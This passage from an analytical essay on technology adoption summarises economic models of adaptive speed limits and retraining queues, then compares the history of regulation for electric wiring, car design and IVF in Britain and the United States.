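Which kind of learning is realistic depends on the harm. Testing before release works for many medicines and building materials because they behave much the same in trials as they do later. It works less well when the harm depends on how people respond. Gans gives the example of a social media algorithm that looks harmless at first but has broader effects on behaviour once deployed. With harms like these, as with smog from cars, slower adoption also means slower learning.

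### Adaptive speed limits

Learning by deploying and learning by waiting can also happen together. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that decides each period how far to scale up a technology and cannot scale it back down. Both scaling up and waiting produce information, but scaling up may lock in harm, while waiting postpones the benefits.

Some harms appear only after both wide use and a long wait. If a drug injured one user in 10,000 after ten years, neither a million users in its first year nor a hundred users over a decade would be likely to reveal the problem.

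The firm in this model may know more than the regulator. It is also more willing to take risks than society is, because it gains disproportionately from success or bears only part of the harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, a ceiling on the technology's scale that the regulator updates in each period. In simplified notation, the penalty is:

penalty in period t = 0 if s_t ≤ c_t, and infinite if s_t > c_t

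Here s_t is the scale the firm chooses, which can be anything up to the ceiling c_t.

To set the ceiling, the regulator works out how far it would scale the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information. It chooses the path that maximises the expected value of:

V(μ_1, s_1) + βV(μ_2, s_2) + β²V(μ_3, s_3) + …

V is society's benefit in one period. It depends on the scale and on μ, which here is the probability that the technology is good. The factor β, which is below 1, gives later periods less weight. For example, a regulator might set a ceiling of 10,000 users in the first year, then raise it to 100,000 in the second if nothing worrying turns up and leave it unchanged if something does. The regulator cannot lower the ceiling, because the firm cannot scale back down.

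Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this rule is robust, meaning that it gives society the best possible worst-case guarantee. The guarantee holds however the firm learns and however much its interests differ from society's, provided that the firm is more willing to take risks than society, as the model assumes. In the worst case, the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, so no rule can do better than the regulator's own plan. If the firm knows more, it may stop below the ceiling. Because it accepts more risk than society does, a step that looks too dangerous to the firm is also too dangerous for society. The argument would fail for a firm that was more cautious than society, such as one afraid of lawsuits.

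The adaptive ceiling is also time-consistent, which means that the regulator never has a reason to abandon it later, because it already takes new evidence into account. A regulator that had instead promised never to allow more than 10,000 users would want to break that promise after five harmless years, and a firm that expected this might behave differently from the start. When the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the adaptive ceiling is the only robust rule that is also time-consistent.

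All of this assumes that the regulator can observe the scale of deployment. The firm may know things about the risks that the regulator does not, but if it could also hide how far it had scaled up, the regulator could not tell whether it had crossed the ceiling and so could not enforce the limit. The regulator also needs some information of its own about the harm to decide when to raise the ceiling. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open how anyone would monitor and enforce such a limit.

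They also don't claim that AI needs one now. They think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from continued scaling.

### A queue for retraining

Slower spread can help even if nobody learns anything new. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) assumes that AI will eventually automate 35% of work tasks whatever the speed of adoption, and that everyone can foresee this. Displaced workers need retraining, but the retraining system can handle only a limited number each year. If too many arrive at once, a queue forms, and some people give up on working.

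Adoption in the model follows a logistic curve. The number of workers displaced each year, as a share of the workforce, is:

0.35 × k × a × (1 − a)

Here a is the share of the eventual automation that has happened, and k is the speed of adoption. The expression peaks at 0.35 × k/4, when a is one half. That is 2.625% of the workforce a year at the slower speed (k = 0.3) and 8.75% at the faster one (k = 1).

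| | Slower adoption | Faster adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Years from 10% to 90% adoption | 14.6 | 4.4 |
| Total displaced, as a share of the workforce | 31.5% | 31.5% |
| Peak displacement per year, as a share of the workforce | 2.625% | 8.75% |
| Displaced workers who persistently leave the labour force | 8.0% | 26.0% |
| The same people, as a share of the workforce | about 2.5% | about 8.2% |

The number of people who complete retraining each year is:

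Z(1 − e^(−1.26U/Z))

When the queue for retraining is short, retraining takes about nine and a half months on average. In the main scenario, Levy Yeyati assumes that the system can handle at most 2.625% of the workforce a year, equal to the peak under slower adoption. If the queue grew to 5% of the workforce and stayed there, the average time would be about two years.

Long waits make disability benefits or early retirement more attractive. More retrained workers also enter their new industries at once, which temporarily lowers wages there and makes retraining less worthwhile.

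Levy Yeyati calibrated the model so that slower adoption produces the 8% figure found in a January 2024 US survey of displaced workers. The rise to 26% is the model's result. Halving retraining capacity in the model raises exits from 24.4% to 45.3%.

The model also includes the productivity gains that faster adoption brings forward. For the faster path to break even on market output alone, AI has to raise labour productivity by 12.0% between the start of the transition and full adoption. To break even on welfare, which also gives some value to time spent outside work, the increase has to be 7.2%. Both figures are total increases over the transition, not yearly growth rates.

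Levy Yeyati compares these thresholds with possible gains of 4.1% and 9.4%, based on work by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. A 9.4% gain would justify the faster path if judged by welfare but not by market output, and a 4.1% gain would not justify it by either measure.

Preparation can partly substitute for slower adoption. Doubling retraining capacity lowers the welfare threshold from 7.2% to 3.4%. Halving capacity raises the threshold to 9.0%, but cutting it further lowers the threshold again, to 7.6% in the scarcest case. When capacity is that scarce, so many people leave the labour force even under slower adoption that faster adoption adds fewer exits. A low threshold can therefore mean either that a country is well prepared or that many of its workers will leave the labour force at either speed.

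Companies have little reason to consider the queue. Levy Yeyati estimates that displacing one extra worker at the peak of the slower path costs other people in the retraining system the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings. Five years later, the cost is 0.46 years. A company that ignores this difference may automate at the peak even when society would benefit from waiting.

The main weakness is that Levy Yeyati had to assume a figure for retraining capacity, because nobody has measured it. The results also depend on how much work AI eventually automates. If AI automates 25% of tasks instead of 35%, the welfare threshold falls to 3.8%, and at 45% it rises to 9.9%. The case for slower adoption is therefore strongest if AI replaces a lot of work and countries cannot expand retraining in time.

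### What the models leave out

All three models include the benefits lost by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman include lost output, Koh and Sanguanmoo discount later gains, and Levy Yeyati counts earlier productivity as a benefit of faster adoption. Only the basic version of the pilot example leaves out these losses. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) adds another drawback of waiting, which is that people may remain exposed to danger while developers pause to study it. In that model, an extra month is worth taking only if what developers learn reduces later risk by more than the risk people face during that month.

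None of the three models includes lobbying. Their regulators want what is best for society and act on the evidence. Lancieri's *AI regulation* describes how companies can capture regulators by sharing profits with places that agree to regulate them lightly. Under an adaptive speed limit, companies can lobby over a new decision in every period, and a regulator under pressure might raise the limit even when the evidence is weak. Time-consistency does not prevent this, because it assumes the regulator still wants what is best for society.

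The models also leave out rival countries, which can reverse the answer. Suppose that a rival launches the product from the pilot example regardless, that its harm crosses borders, and that a second launch would not make the harm any worse. Refusing the product is then worth −12 on average, because it no longer avoids the harm, while launching is still worth −4. Each country may therefore launch a product that both would be better off without. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a model of when to release AI systems that anyone can download, includes the possibility that people who need a system for defence will get a substitute elsewhere while its developer waits.

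If firms can hide their use of a technology, they could exceed a speed limit while appearing to comply with it. Hidden harm is a problem for Acemoglu and Lensman's model too. They assume that everyone notices a disaster as soon as it happens, so each year without one is evidence that the technology is safe. If a harm can build up unnoticed for decades, as it did with leaded petrol, those years are much weaker evidence of safety, and a government that followed their rule would expand adoption too soon.

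## Did slow, visible spread bring timely rules for electricity and the car?

Electricity and the car both spread slowly and visibly, but safety rules came early for electric wiring and late for car design. Both technologies took decades to reach most American households, and both killed people in public streets. New York's fire insurers had written rules for electric wiring before Edison's Pearl Street station opened in 1882. Congress did not regulate the safety of car design until 1966, when about four in five households owned a car.

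The table lists the main American rules on electricity alongside the share of homes that had it. National figures begin in 1907, when 8% of homes had it, so the earlier shares must have been lower.

| Year | Step | Homes with electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 1881 | New York fire insurers adopt a wiring standard | Almost none |
| 1884 | New York State orders overhead wires in its big cities underground | Under 8% |
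| 1889 | New York City begins tearing down dangerous wires | Under 8% |
| 1897 | First National Electrical Code | Under 8% |
| 1907–1922 | Nearly thirty states create utility commissions | 8%, rising to about 40% |
| 1935 | Federal law on utility holding companies | Between 68% and 79% |
| 1936 | Federal law on rural electrification | Between 68% and 79%, but far fewer farms |

### Overhead wires in New York

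Fire was the first electrical danger that anyone tried to control. In May 1881 Thomas Edison assured New York's fire insurers that his lighting was "absolutely free from any possible danger from fire", according to the textbook *Electricity for the Entertainment Electrician & Technician*. New England had at least 23 electrical fires by the end of that year. The New York Board of Fire Underwriters, an insurers' association, adopted a wiring standard in October 1881, eleven months before Edison's Pearl Street power station opened. The standard, reproduced in *Text of 1881 "Code"*, required wires to have 50% more conductivity than their lamps needed, a double coating of insulation and non-conducting fastenings.

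The danger in the streets came from arc lights, very bright lamps that ran on high voltage. According to an online history by the City University of New York, the first central arc-light station opened in 1880, and by 1886 more than 1,500 arc lights lit the city. Edison buried his wires, but his competitors hung theirs from poles because that was much cheaper. Wires often snapped and lashed across the street.

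Legislators reacted fairly quickly. The New York Supreme Court's *United States Illuminating Co. v. Grant* (1889) describes three state laws. In 1884 the state ordered electric wires in its largest cities to be buried by November 1885. Nobody could meet that deadline, so an 1885 law appointed commissioners to plan underground conduits, and an 1887 law gave their powers to a Board of Electrical Control that included the mayor. But whenever the city tried to make companies bury their wires, businessmen such as Jay Gould, the head of Western Union, won court orders against it.

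Meanwhile people kept dying, including a 15-year-old pedlar killed by a dangling wire in April 1888. Mandelstam's teaching guide, *Invisible but Essential*, quotes a newspaper editorial arguing that a millionaire's death might have got the wires buried. A year later, in *Western Union Tel. Co. v. Mayor of the City of New York*, a federal court upheld most of the burial laws, but many wires stayed up.

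The standoff ended in October 1889. A live wire killed the lineman Charles Erdmann on 8 October, and the next day the Board told companies to stop using overhead wires until its expert had certified them as safe. On 11 October another lineman, John Feeks, died on the wires above a lunchtime crowd. According to CUNY, thousands of people watched as his body hung there for more than an hour. The next day the mayor ordered badly insulated wires removed. The city's arc lights then went off, causing a blackout, according to History News Network.

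The companies obtained one more injunction, but an appeal court reversed it the same year. The judges said that a badly insulated wire over a street was a public nuisance, and that the city could remove it without notice because "human life is more sacred than the forms of legal procedure". The companies complained that the Board had refused them permission to make repairs. The court replied that they could have sued for permission but had not.

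The rule was already five years old when the public deaths made judges unwilling to keep blocking it. According to CUNY, all the poles came down over the next few years, but Mandelstam describes lines on poles and rooftops for several decades more, so the quick clearance probably covered only part of the city.

The number of deaths was small. The Auckland Star's *Deaths from Electricity* (1890) reports an official list of 116 in the United States over nine years, including 25 in New York City in the last two, though experts put the national total at 200 or more. A trade paper, the *Electrician*, suspected "interested parties" of spreading alarm. Edison, who sold direct current, was indeed competing with companies that sold alternating current. Harold Brown, who campaigned against alternating current, sent Edison a list of victims that month, and his *Letter from Harold P Brown to Thomas Alva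 Edison* gives the type of current that killed each one. Deaths on the wires were visible to anyone, but a competitor's count of them also helped make the danger known.

### Why fire insurers wrote the wiring rules

Wiring inside buildings was much harder to see than wires over Broadway, but its failures left evidence. An electrical fire happens at a particular time and place, and an inspector can often trace it to a bad joint or an overloaded wire. Insurers bore much of the cost of fires and were able to do something about it. According to Baranoff, a historian of fire insurance, by 1890 they covered close to 60% of the property that burned in the United States. They had reason to fear a single bad fire, since the Chicago fire of 1871 had bankrupted 68 insurers and the Boston fire of 1872 another 32.

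Insurers could also change what owners did. Local boards of insurance agents inspected buildings, and some charged more for specific defects, such as missing fire doors. The same boards fixed prices, which many customers resented and 19 states had outlawed by 1906. But price-fixing made it easier for insurers to fund safety work. An insurer that researched wiring on its own would have paid the whole cost while its competitors shared the benefit. *Insurance for Physical Climate Risk Management* (Crawford and Goh, 2025) reports that the National Board of Fire Underwriters represented over 90% of American insurance premiums by 1875.

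Insurers still had to be prompted to support electrical testing. William Merrill, a young electrical inspector, urged Boston's fire insurers to set up a system for testing equipment before its sale, but they turned him down. The Chicago World's Fair of 1893 then put miles of new wiring in buildings of plaster and jute. Underwriters Laboratories' own history, *Engineering Progress* (2016), reports that insurers considered refusing cover, then brought Merrill to Chicago to inspect the site and issued policies partly because of what he found. In 1894 local insurers funded a laboratory for him, which became Underwriters Laboratories. It started with equipment that Brady's *129 Years* values at $350, and it completed 75 tests in 1895.

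By then the country had five conflicting wiring codes, according to *NEC History*. Insurers, engineers, architects, street railways and electric light companies met to agree on one, and sent a draft to 1,200 people for comment, according to the trade magazine *Electrical Contractor*. The result was the National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code* of 1897. It required installers to treat every wire as bare, however good its insulation, to solder every joint, and to keep the current in each size of wire below a stated limit to prevent overheating.

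The code was a set of recommendations, but an owner who wanted insurance had good reason to follow it. Cities and states later drew on it for their building codes. Manufacturers also paid to have Underwriters Laboratories inspect their products. Crawford and Goh report that Underwriters Laboratories issued 50 million labels in 1915 and 50 million a month by 1923.

Very few American homes had electricity in 1897, so electricians wired more than nine-tenths of the country's homes after the code existed. This is the best evidence in the history of either technology for the value of slow spread. It is much less clear how many fires the code prevented. Crawford and Goh credit early codes and standards with much of today's fire safety, but the 54% fall in home fires they cite took place between 1980 and 2023.

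### Monopoly and unserved farms

Rules on the electricity business came later. Nearly thirty states created public utility commissions between 1907 and 1922, according to the economic historian Troesken. These commissions regulated the prices and service of companies that often had no local competitor.

The purpose of state commissions is disputed, and protecting customers from monopoly may not have been the main one. Knittel (2006), in *The Adoption of State Electricity Regulation*, finds that states adopted regulation sooner where generating capacity was short and fewer homes had electricity. Those states may have used regulation to encourage companies to build, and so speed up electrification. Neufeld (2008), in *Corruption, Quasi-Rents, and the Regulation of Electric Utilities*, finds that the data fit a related explanation. A company cannot move a power station after building it, so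 corrupt city politicians could threaten its permit and demand a share of its income. State commissions offered companies some protection from this.

The state commissions could do little about holding companies, which owned controlling stakes in many local utilities. A household could see its bill but not how companies several layers above its utility affected it. The Congressional Research Service recounts that the Federal Trade Commission in 1928 called the structure "frequently a menace to the investor or the consumer or both", and that state commissions lacked the authority and resources to control it. Between 1929 and 1936, 53 holding companies went into bankruptcy or receivership. A binding federal law came in 1935, seven years after the official warning and after a financial collapse. It required interstate gas and electricity companies to register with the Securities and Exchange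 Commission and disclose their finances and structure, according to the encyclopedia entry *Public Utilities Holding Company Act*.

Farms waited longest, and only 9% had electricity in 1929. Anyone who drove out of town at night could see where the lights stopped, but an unlit farmhouse led to no fire claims and drew no crowds. Power companies saved money by not serving farms, since a long line to a few customers earned little. Help came in 1936, 54 years after the Pearl Street station opened, when Congress made the federal loan program for rural lines permanent.

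### Early rules for cars

The car got early rules, but they governed how people used it. In 1901, Connecticut set speed limits of 12 miles an hour in towns and 15 in the country. Massachusetts and Missouri began licensing drivers in 1903. Traffic signals, lane markings and parking rules followed as traffic grew.

Norms also adapted early, but an organised industry shaped the change and shifted much of the responsibility for accidents onto pedestrians. In *Fighting Traffic* (2008), the historian Peter Norton describes city streets around 1910 as places where people walked, traded and played, and where the public tended to blame the motorist when a car killed a child. In 1923, 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition to require devices that would limit every car in the city to 25 miles an hour. Car dealers and motor clubs campaigned against the measure, and voters rejected it. Motoring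 groups then promoted the word "jaywalker" to ridicule people who crossed where they liked, and backed ordinances that confined pedestrians to crossings.

Official safety campaigns in the following decades concentrated on better roads, driver education and traffic policing. This focus had a reasonable basis, because drivers cause most crashes. Mashaw and Harfst, in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, cite a 2008 federal survey that attributed about 95% of accidents to driver error or road conditions and only 2.4% to vehicle failure.

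But a driver's mistake can cause a crash without being the only cause of the injuries. If a driver looks away and hits a tree at 30 miles an hour, whether he dies may depend on whether the steering column goes through his chest. Police reports recorded the mistake and newspapers counted the dead, so the deaths were visible, but neither gave readers much reason to think about the part that car design played in them.

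Insurers had corrected this problem with wiring, but they did not do so with cars. Three insurance associations founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety only in 1959, and it became a scientific research body in 1968, after the federal law. One likely reason is that car crashes never threatened to ruin insurers. A fire in one badly wired building could destroy a whole district, but crashes happen separately and in fairly predictable numbers, so an insurer can cover them by raising premiums.

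### What changed in 1965 and 1966

By the early 1950s researchers at Cornell University were studying how car interiors injured people in crashes, but their work had little influence on what carmakers sold. In November 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader brought the issue to a wide public in *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused manufacturers of knowingly selling dangerous designs. He emphasized the "second collision", in which the occupant hits the inside of the car. This gave people a way to hold the manufacturer responsible for an injury even when the driver was at fault for the crash.

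General Motors then made the book famous. Reporters learned that the company had hired private detectives to investigate Nader, and in March 1966 its president apologised to him at a televised Senate hearing. Road deaths were rising, to about 47,000 in 1965, but their number cannot explain the timing of the law, because the country had passed its millionth road death in 1951 without adopting one. By 1966 the public had a new explanation that blamed car design, and a scandal that made General Motors look like the culprit.

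Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act unanimously in 1966, although about one in six Americans worked in making, supplying or servicing cars. According to Mashaw and Harfst, legislators believed that safety did not sell cars and that drivers would not change their behavior, so government had to force manufacturers to build cars in which people could survive a crash. The law created the agency that became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and let it set standards for all new cars.

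NHTSA had the power to make rules but did not always make good ones. It lost six of the ten court cases over its rules between 1968 and 1978. Judges asked for real-world proof that new devices would work, which was hard to supply when few cars had them. Most vehicles had seat belts by 1970, but only 25–30% of motorists wore them (Lee, Hounshell and Veloso, 2007, in *Innovation and Technology Policy*). NHTSA therefore required protection that worked without any action by the occupant, such as airbags, from 1973. A court struck down most of that rule but left in place a device that stopped a car from starting until its occupants buckled up. The device appeared in 1974 models. Drivers hated it, and Congress banned it that year, although supporters estimated that it might save 10,000 lives annually.

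### Deaths per mile before and after the law

Federal statistics put the death rate at about 24 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1921, 5.5 in 1966 and 1.5 in 2000. The rate fell by about 3.2% a year in the 45 years before the 1966 law and about 3.7% a year in the 34 years after it. The slightly faster decline suggests that the law made only a modest difference. Its effect would be much larger, however, if the rate would otherwise have kept rising as it did between 1961 and 1966, when it went up by about 12%.

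The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that the standards had not reduced deaths, because drivers who felt safer took more risks and endangered pedestrians. Other researchers have disputed his statistics. In 2015, NHTSA estimated that vehicle safety technologies saved about 613,000 lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. That estimate counts lives saved by the equipment whether or not a rule required it, so it does not measure the effect of the law. Mashaw and Harfst conclude from the agency's research that much of the fall in death rates would have happened without safety technology. Better roads and emergency care are likely reasons.

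The equipment clearly saves lives, but it is uncertain how much sooner the law brought it into cars. The answer probably differs by period. Mashaw and Harfst find that the early standards forced some changes that manufacturers did not want, while many later ones required equipment that manufacturers were already installing.

### Slow spread as a condition for rules

Wiring rules came early because fire insurers were losing money, could inspect buildings and already had an organisation through which to act. If electricity had spread twice as fast, they would have had the same reasons to write a code, and probably stronger ones, so the speed of adoption does not explain the difference between the two technologies. The scale of visible harm does not explain it either. Twenty-five recorded deaths in two years were enough to get wires taken down in New York, while cars killed more than a million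 Americans before Congress regulated their design.

Slow spread did make the early electrical code more valuable, because the code came before most homes were wired. Wiring stays inside walls for decades and is expensive to replace. A car lasts perhaps ten or fifteen years, so even a very late standard for new cars can reach nearly every car on the road within a couple of decades. This is partly why the 1966 law could still do some good. But it came too late for the people who had already died in crashes, and it didn't change the streets and suburbs that Americans had built around driving.

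## Why did IVF lead to licensing in Britain and little federal law in the United States?

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) means fertilising an egg outside the body and placing the embryo in the womb. The first birth, in 1978, made headlines in both Britain and the United States, and clinics in both countries later used much the same technique. Britain had a national licensing authority by 1991. In 1992, Congress passed its main law on fertility clinics, which dealt with how they report their success rates. Because the technology and its publicity were so similar in the two countries, they cannot by themselves explain why the laws differed.

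### Nine quiet years and one birth

The Cambridge scientist Robert Edwards first fertilised human eggs in a laboratory in 1968 and published the result in 1969, according to Progress Educational Trust's summary of a lecture by the fertility specialist Peter Braude. Edwards worked openly and debated the ethics with lawyers and theologians. But *Robert Edwards*, a history of his research, finds that few British institutions would discuss the ethics seriously until the technique had produced a baby. The Medical Research Council (MRC), which distributes government research money, refused to fund Edwards and his partner, the gynaecologist Patrick Steptoe.

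Louise Brown's birth on 25 July 1978 was a focusing event, meaning a sudden, widely noticed event that puts a problem on the political agenda. Most focusing events are disasters or scandals, but this one was the birth of a healthy baby. The only comparable reaction Braude could think of came in 2018, when a scientist announced that he had secretly created gene-edited babies.

The British government did not set up an inquiry until 1982, four years after the first IVF birth. *A 14-day limit for bioethics* cites the historian Duncan Wilson's finding that public attitudes became more critical after the initial excitement passed. Clinics also had to decide what to do with embryos left over from treatment. *The Emergence and Development of Bioethics in the UK* describes the inquiry as a response to growing unease in the press. Ministers wanted a chair from outside science and medicine, and chose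 the philosopher Mary Warnock.

### Why Warnock's committee chose 14 days

*How the conversation around IVF has changed over 50 years* (Franklin, 2020) reports from the committee's files that the letters it received ran 50 to one against IVF, embryo research and surrogacy. The committee still agreed in November 1983 to recommend allowing research on embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation.

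The biologist Anne McLaren, a committee member, supplied the scientific reasons. At about that time an embryo develops the primitive streak, the first sign of the body's layout, and loses the ability to split into identical twins. Warnock wanted the law to count days because scientists could not argue about the date. If the law named a stage of development instead, they could argue about whether a slow embryo had reached it, or discover another stage that seemed more important.

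The committee's July 1984 report made 63 recommendations. The most important was to create a statutory body to license fertility treatment and embryo research. The MRC, the British Medical Association and the Church of England welcomed the report, while the Catholic Church, anti-abortion groups and many politicians opposed it.

### The bill that ran out of time

Parliament came close to banning embryo research. Theodosiou and Johnson (2011), in *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD*, find that most of those who spoke on the report in both Houses in autumn 1984 were firmly against it. In December the MP Enoch Powell introduced a bill to prohibit creating or using a human embryo except to help a particular woman become pregnant. The bill would have allowed IVF treatment only with a minister's permission. Anti-abortion MPs withdrew bills of their own to give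 Powell's a better chance.

On 15 February 1985 an MP presented the last batch of a petition to protect embryos. The petition had gathered 2 million signatures in less than two months, according to Hansard (1985), the official record of Parliament. The same day, MPs voted 238 to 66 for Powell's bill at its second reading, the first main vote on a bill. According to the Spectator's *Notes* (1985), the vote had probably destroyed any chance of a law based on Warnock's report.

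The bill then got through committee, but its opponents made long speeches at the next stage to stop it reaching a vote. Its supporters had one more chance on 7 June, when Andrew Bowden, an MP who had won first place in a ballot for debating time, proposed that the House sit for as long as it took to finish the bill. Hansard's *Commons Sitting of 7 June 1985* (1985) shows that MPs first spoke more than 25,000 words about a by-election in Wales. Bowden could not begin until 2.15 pm, and the debate had to stop at 2.30. Michael Foot, a former Labour leader, was still arguing against the motion when time ran out.

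A ban may have been less close than the vote of 238 to 66 suggests, because only 304 of the 650 MPs voted and the bill still had to pass the House of Lords. The Spectator's *Save Life and the Bill* (1985), an editorial in favour of the bill, conceded that most of the Cabinet had abstained and that the government was too divided to give the bill extra time. But most of the Lords who had spoken on embryo research also opposed it. If Bowden had started his speech in the morning, Britain might well have banned the research that its licensing authority later oversaw.

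### How British scientists used the delay

Scientists had started organising as soon as they saw how hostile Parliament was. In early 1985 the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority, which inspected clinics and issued licences that had no legal force. Researchers wrote to newspapers and briefed MPs, sometimes working through the night in Parliament.

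Their most effective argument concerned preimplantation genetic diagnosis (PGD), in which a clinic tests cells from an embryo for an inherited disease before deciding whether to place the embryo in the womb. In an early 1985 article, McLaren described PGD as a last resort. In March, while Powell's bill was in committee, she and a colleague wrote in *Nature* that PGD was "almost within the grasp of medical science".

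PGD also divided the opponents of embryo research. Powell approved of testing embryos, so the chairman of an anti-abortion lawyers' group withdrew his support for the bill. Powell's allies challenged the scientists to name the projects that a ban would stop, and for some time the scientists gave only vague answers. By 1990 they had a much better answer in PGD. Five days before the decisive Commons vote, a London team announced the first pregnancies after its use.

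Theodosiou and Johnson argue that the political fight prompted researchers to develop PGD for humans. Johnson was one of the campaigners, so he has a stake in this account, but the dates fit it. Research on human PGD picked up in 1986, about two years before anyone reported copying DNA from a single cell, the method the London team used.

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law in November 1990, and its licensing authority started work in 1991. Creating or using an embryo outside the body without a licence became a crime, with a maximum sentence of ten years for the most serious offences. The Act came 12 years after the first IVF birth and 21 years after Edwards's first publication.

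The delay helped Britain reach a workable law mainly by giving scientists time to form alliances with patients and disability charities and to show MPs a benefit, rather than by letting the public learn from IVF's harms. If opponents of research had used those years better, slow spread could have led to a ban.

The authority has also proved fairly easy to adjust. It later approved research uses that the Warnock committee had not considered, including deriving stem cells from spare embryos, and Parliament amended the law in 2001 and 2008. This flexibility is close to what Collingridge meant by a corrigible decision. But it doesn't prove that British patients received better treatment, and Braude noted that the 1990 Act contained little about patient care.

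### The American board that disappeared

In the United States, embryo research became part of the conflict over abortion before the first IVF baby was born. The Supreme Court legalised abortion nationwide in 1973, and The Conversation reports that Congress, under pressure from anti-abortion groups, halted federal funding for clinical research on embryos in 1974. Time's *HEW panel urges lifting of U.S. ban on IVF research* dates the ban on new IVF grants to August 1975.

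The federal health department's rules allowed it to fund an IVF project only after an Ethics Advisory Board had reviewed the project. The department received an application in 1977 but did not set up the board until 1978. After Louise Brown's birth, the board widened its inquiry to IVF in general. It held eleven public hearings, received over 2,000 letters and other submissions, and reported in May 1979 that federal funding could be acceptable under certain conditions.

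The department closed the board in 1980 but kept the rule that required its approval. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Biomedical Ethics in U.S. Public Policy* (1993), a report for Congress, attributes the closure partly to officials mistakenly thinking that a new presidential commission would do the same job. Knowing that nobody could approve their projects, scientists held back more than 100 grant applications between 1980 and 1987.

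Abortion politics then helped prevent a replacement. In 1985 Congress created its own bioethics committee, but the members of Congress who oversaw it took more than three years to convene its first meeting. The senators among them then split over abortion and could not agree on a chairman. The committee expired in 1989 without issuing a report.

None of this stopped private clinics, which relied more on patients' fees than on federal grants. The first American IVF baby was born in 1981. *The need for regulation in the practice of human assisted reproduction* describes the 1992 law, the Fertility Clinic Success Rate and Certification Act, as an attempt to standardise how clinics report their results. Clinics send these results to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) each year. *Expected advances in human fertility treatments and their likely translational consequences* calls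 the federal approach mostly "hands-off" until 2001. That year, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over some ways of altering embryos, after clinics had injected material from younger women's eggs into older women's eggs.

### What inaction protected in each country

The different outcomes depended heavily on what happened when politicians failed to agree. Abortion politics alone cannot explain them, because the same conflict nearly produced a ban on embryo research in Britain. The research stayed legal there because Powell's bill ran out of time. In the United States, politicians could not agree on a new ethics board, so federal money stayed blocked and private clinics stayed free of federal rules. American opponents of embryo research could keep the funding ban without winning another vote.

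The threat of a ban also gave British scientists a strong reason to accept licensing. American clinics had already lost federal research money and had much less to gain from a federal licence.

Britain had organisations ready to act on IVF, as fire insurers had been with electric wiring. The MRC funded embryo research and the Royal College represented the doctors, so they could persuade laboratories to accept inspection before any law required it. The American government had given up that kind of influence by refusing to fund the work. Some witnesses told the Ethics Advisory Board that if the government paid for IVF research and set rules for it, privately funded researchers would follow them too.

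Other differences probably mattered too. A British government with a majority can usually pass its own bills, and the people who drafted the 1990 Act expected the National Health Service to pay for most IVF. Comparing only two countries can't show how much each difference mattered.

The Australian state of Victoria acted much faster than Britain or the United States. Its first IVF baby was born in 1980, and its parliament passed the Infertility (Medical Procedures) Act in 1984, though much of the Act took effect only in 1988. Victoria's legislators had no more experience of IVF than Britain's, so it is possible to learn enough to pass a law in less than Britain's 12 years.

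### What the opinion polls measured

People often cite IVF as proof that the public accepts a new technology once it can see the results. Reason's *From Yuck to Yippee* makes this argument by contrasting a 1969 Harris poll with a Gallup poll from August 1978. Kiefer's *Gallup Brain* (2003) gives details of the second poll, taken less than two weeks after Louise Brown's birth. The Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979) adds a Harris poll of American women from the same month. Kovacs, Morgan and colleagues (2003) report the longest series of polls, from Australia, in *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology*.

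| Poll | What it asked | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1969 (Harris) | Whether producing test-tube babies was "against God's will" | A majority said it was | Reason |
| United States, August 1978 (Gallup) | Whether people opposed IVF because it was "not natural" or favoured it because it would let infertile couples have a child | 60% in favour, 28% opposed | Kiefer |
| United States, August 1978 (Harris, women only) | Whether to ban IVF as standard practice until research had checked for birth defects | 63% for a ban, 24% for making IVF available at once | Ethics Advisory Board |
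| Britain, April 1985 (Marplan) | Whether people supported embryo research, then whether they would if it helped eliminate genetic diseases | 32%, then 51% | Theodosiou and Johnson |
| Australia, July 1981 and November 2001 (Morgan) | Whether people approved of IVF "for helping married couples who can't have children" | 77%, then 86% | Kovacs and colleagues |

The two American polls that Reason contrasts used different questions, so they do not measure a change of opinion. Someone could think IVF was against God's will and still favour it for a couple who had no other way to have a child. Gallup's question also included a sympathetic reason to say yes. Opinion may well have shifted after the birth, but these polls cannot show by how much, or separate the effect of publicity from the effect of the news that the baby was healthy.

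Polls found that 93% of Americans had heard about the birth. Many people who approved of IVF also wanted strict rules. In the 1978 Harris poll, 85% of women thought that IVF should be an option for couples who could not otherwise have children, but most wanted it kept out of ordinary medical practice until researchers had tested its safety, a restriction that Congress did not enact.

The Australian figures are better evidence of a real change, because the pollsters asked the same question in 14 surveys of about 1,000 people each. But approval was already 77% in the first survey, when very few Australians could have met a child born through IVF. It then fell by eight percentage points within a year, which Kovacs and colleagues think may reflect bad publicity about practices such as discarding embryos. They link the later rise to frequent discussion in the media and to the growing number of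 IVF births, which had reached nearly 2% of all Australian births.

Wider social change may also explain why Australians became more willing to accept some uses of IVF. Approval of lesbian women using donor sperm rose from 7% in 1993 to 31% in 2000, probably more because attitudes towards lesbians changed than because people became familiar with the technique. Acceptance did not grow for every use. Surrogacy in general had 32% support in 1982, and commercial surrogacy had only 30% in 1993.

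In the British poll, mentioning genetic disease raised support for embryo research by 19 points within a single interview, about twice the rise in Australian approval of IVF over 20 years. Letters and petitions are an even less reliable guide to public opinion, because they mostly come from people who already feel strongly. They can still influence politicians, who see letters every day but may see a poll only occasionally.

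### Choosing embryos by genetic score

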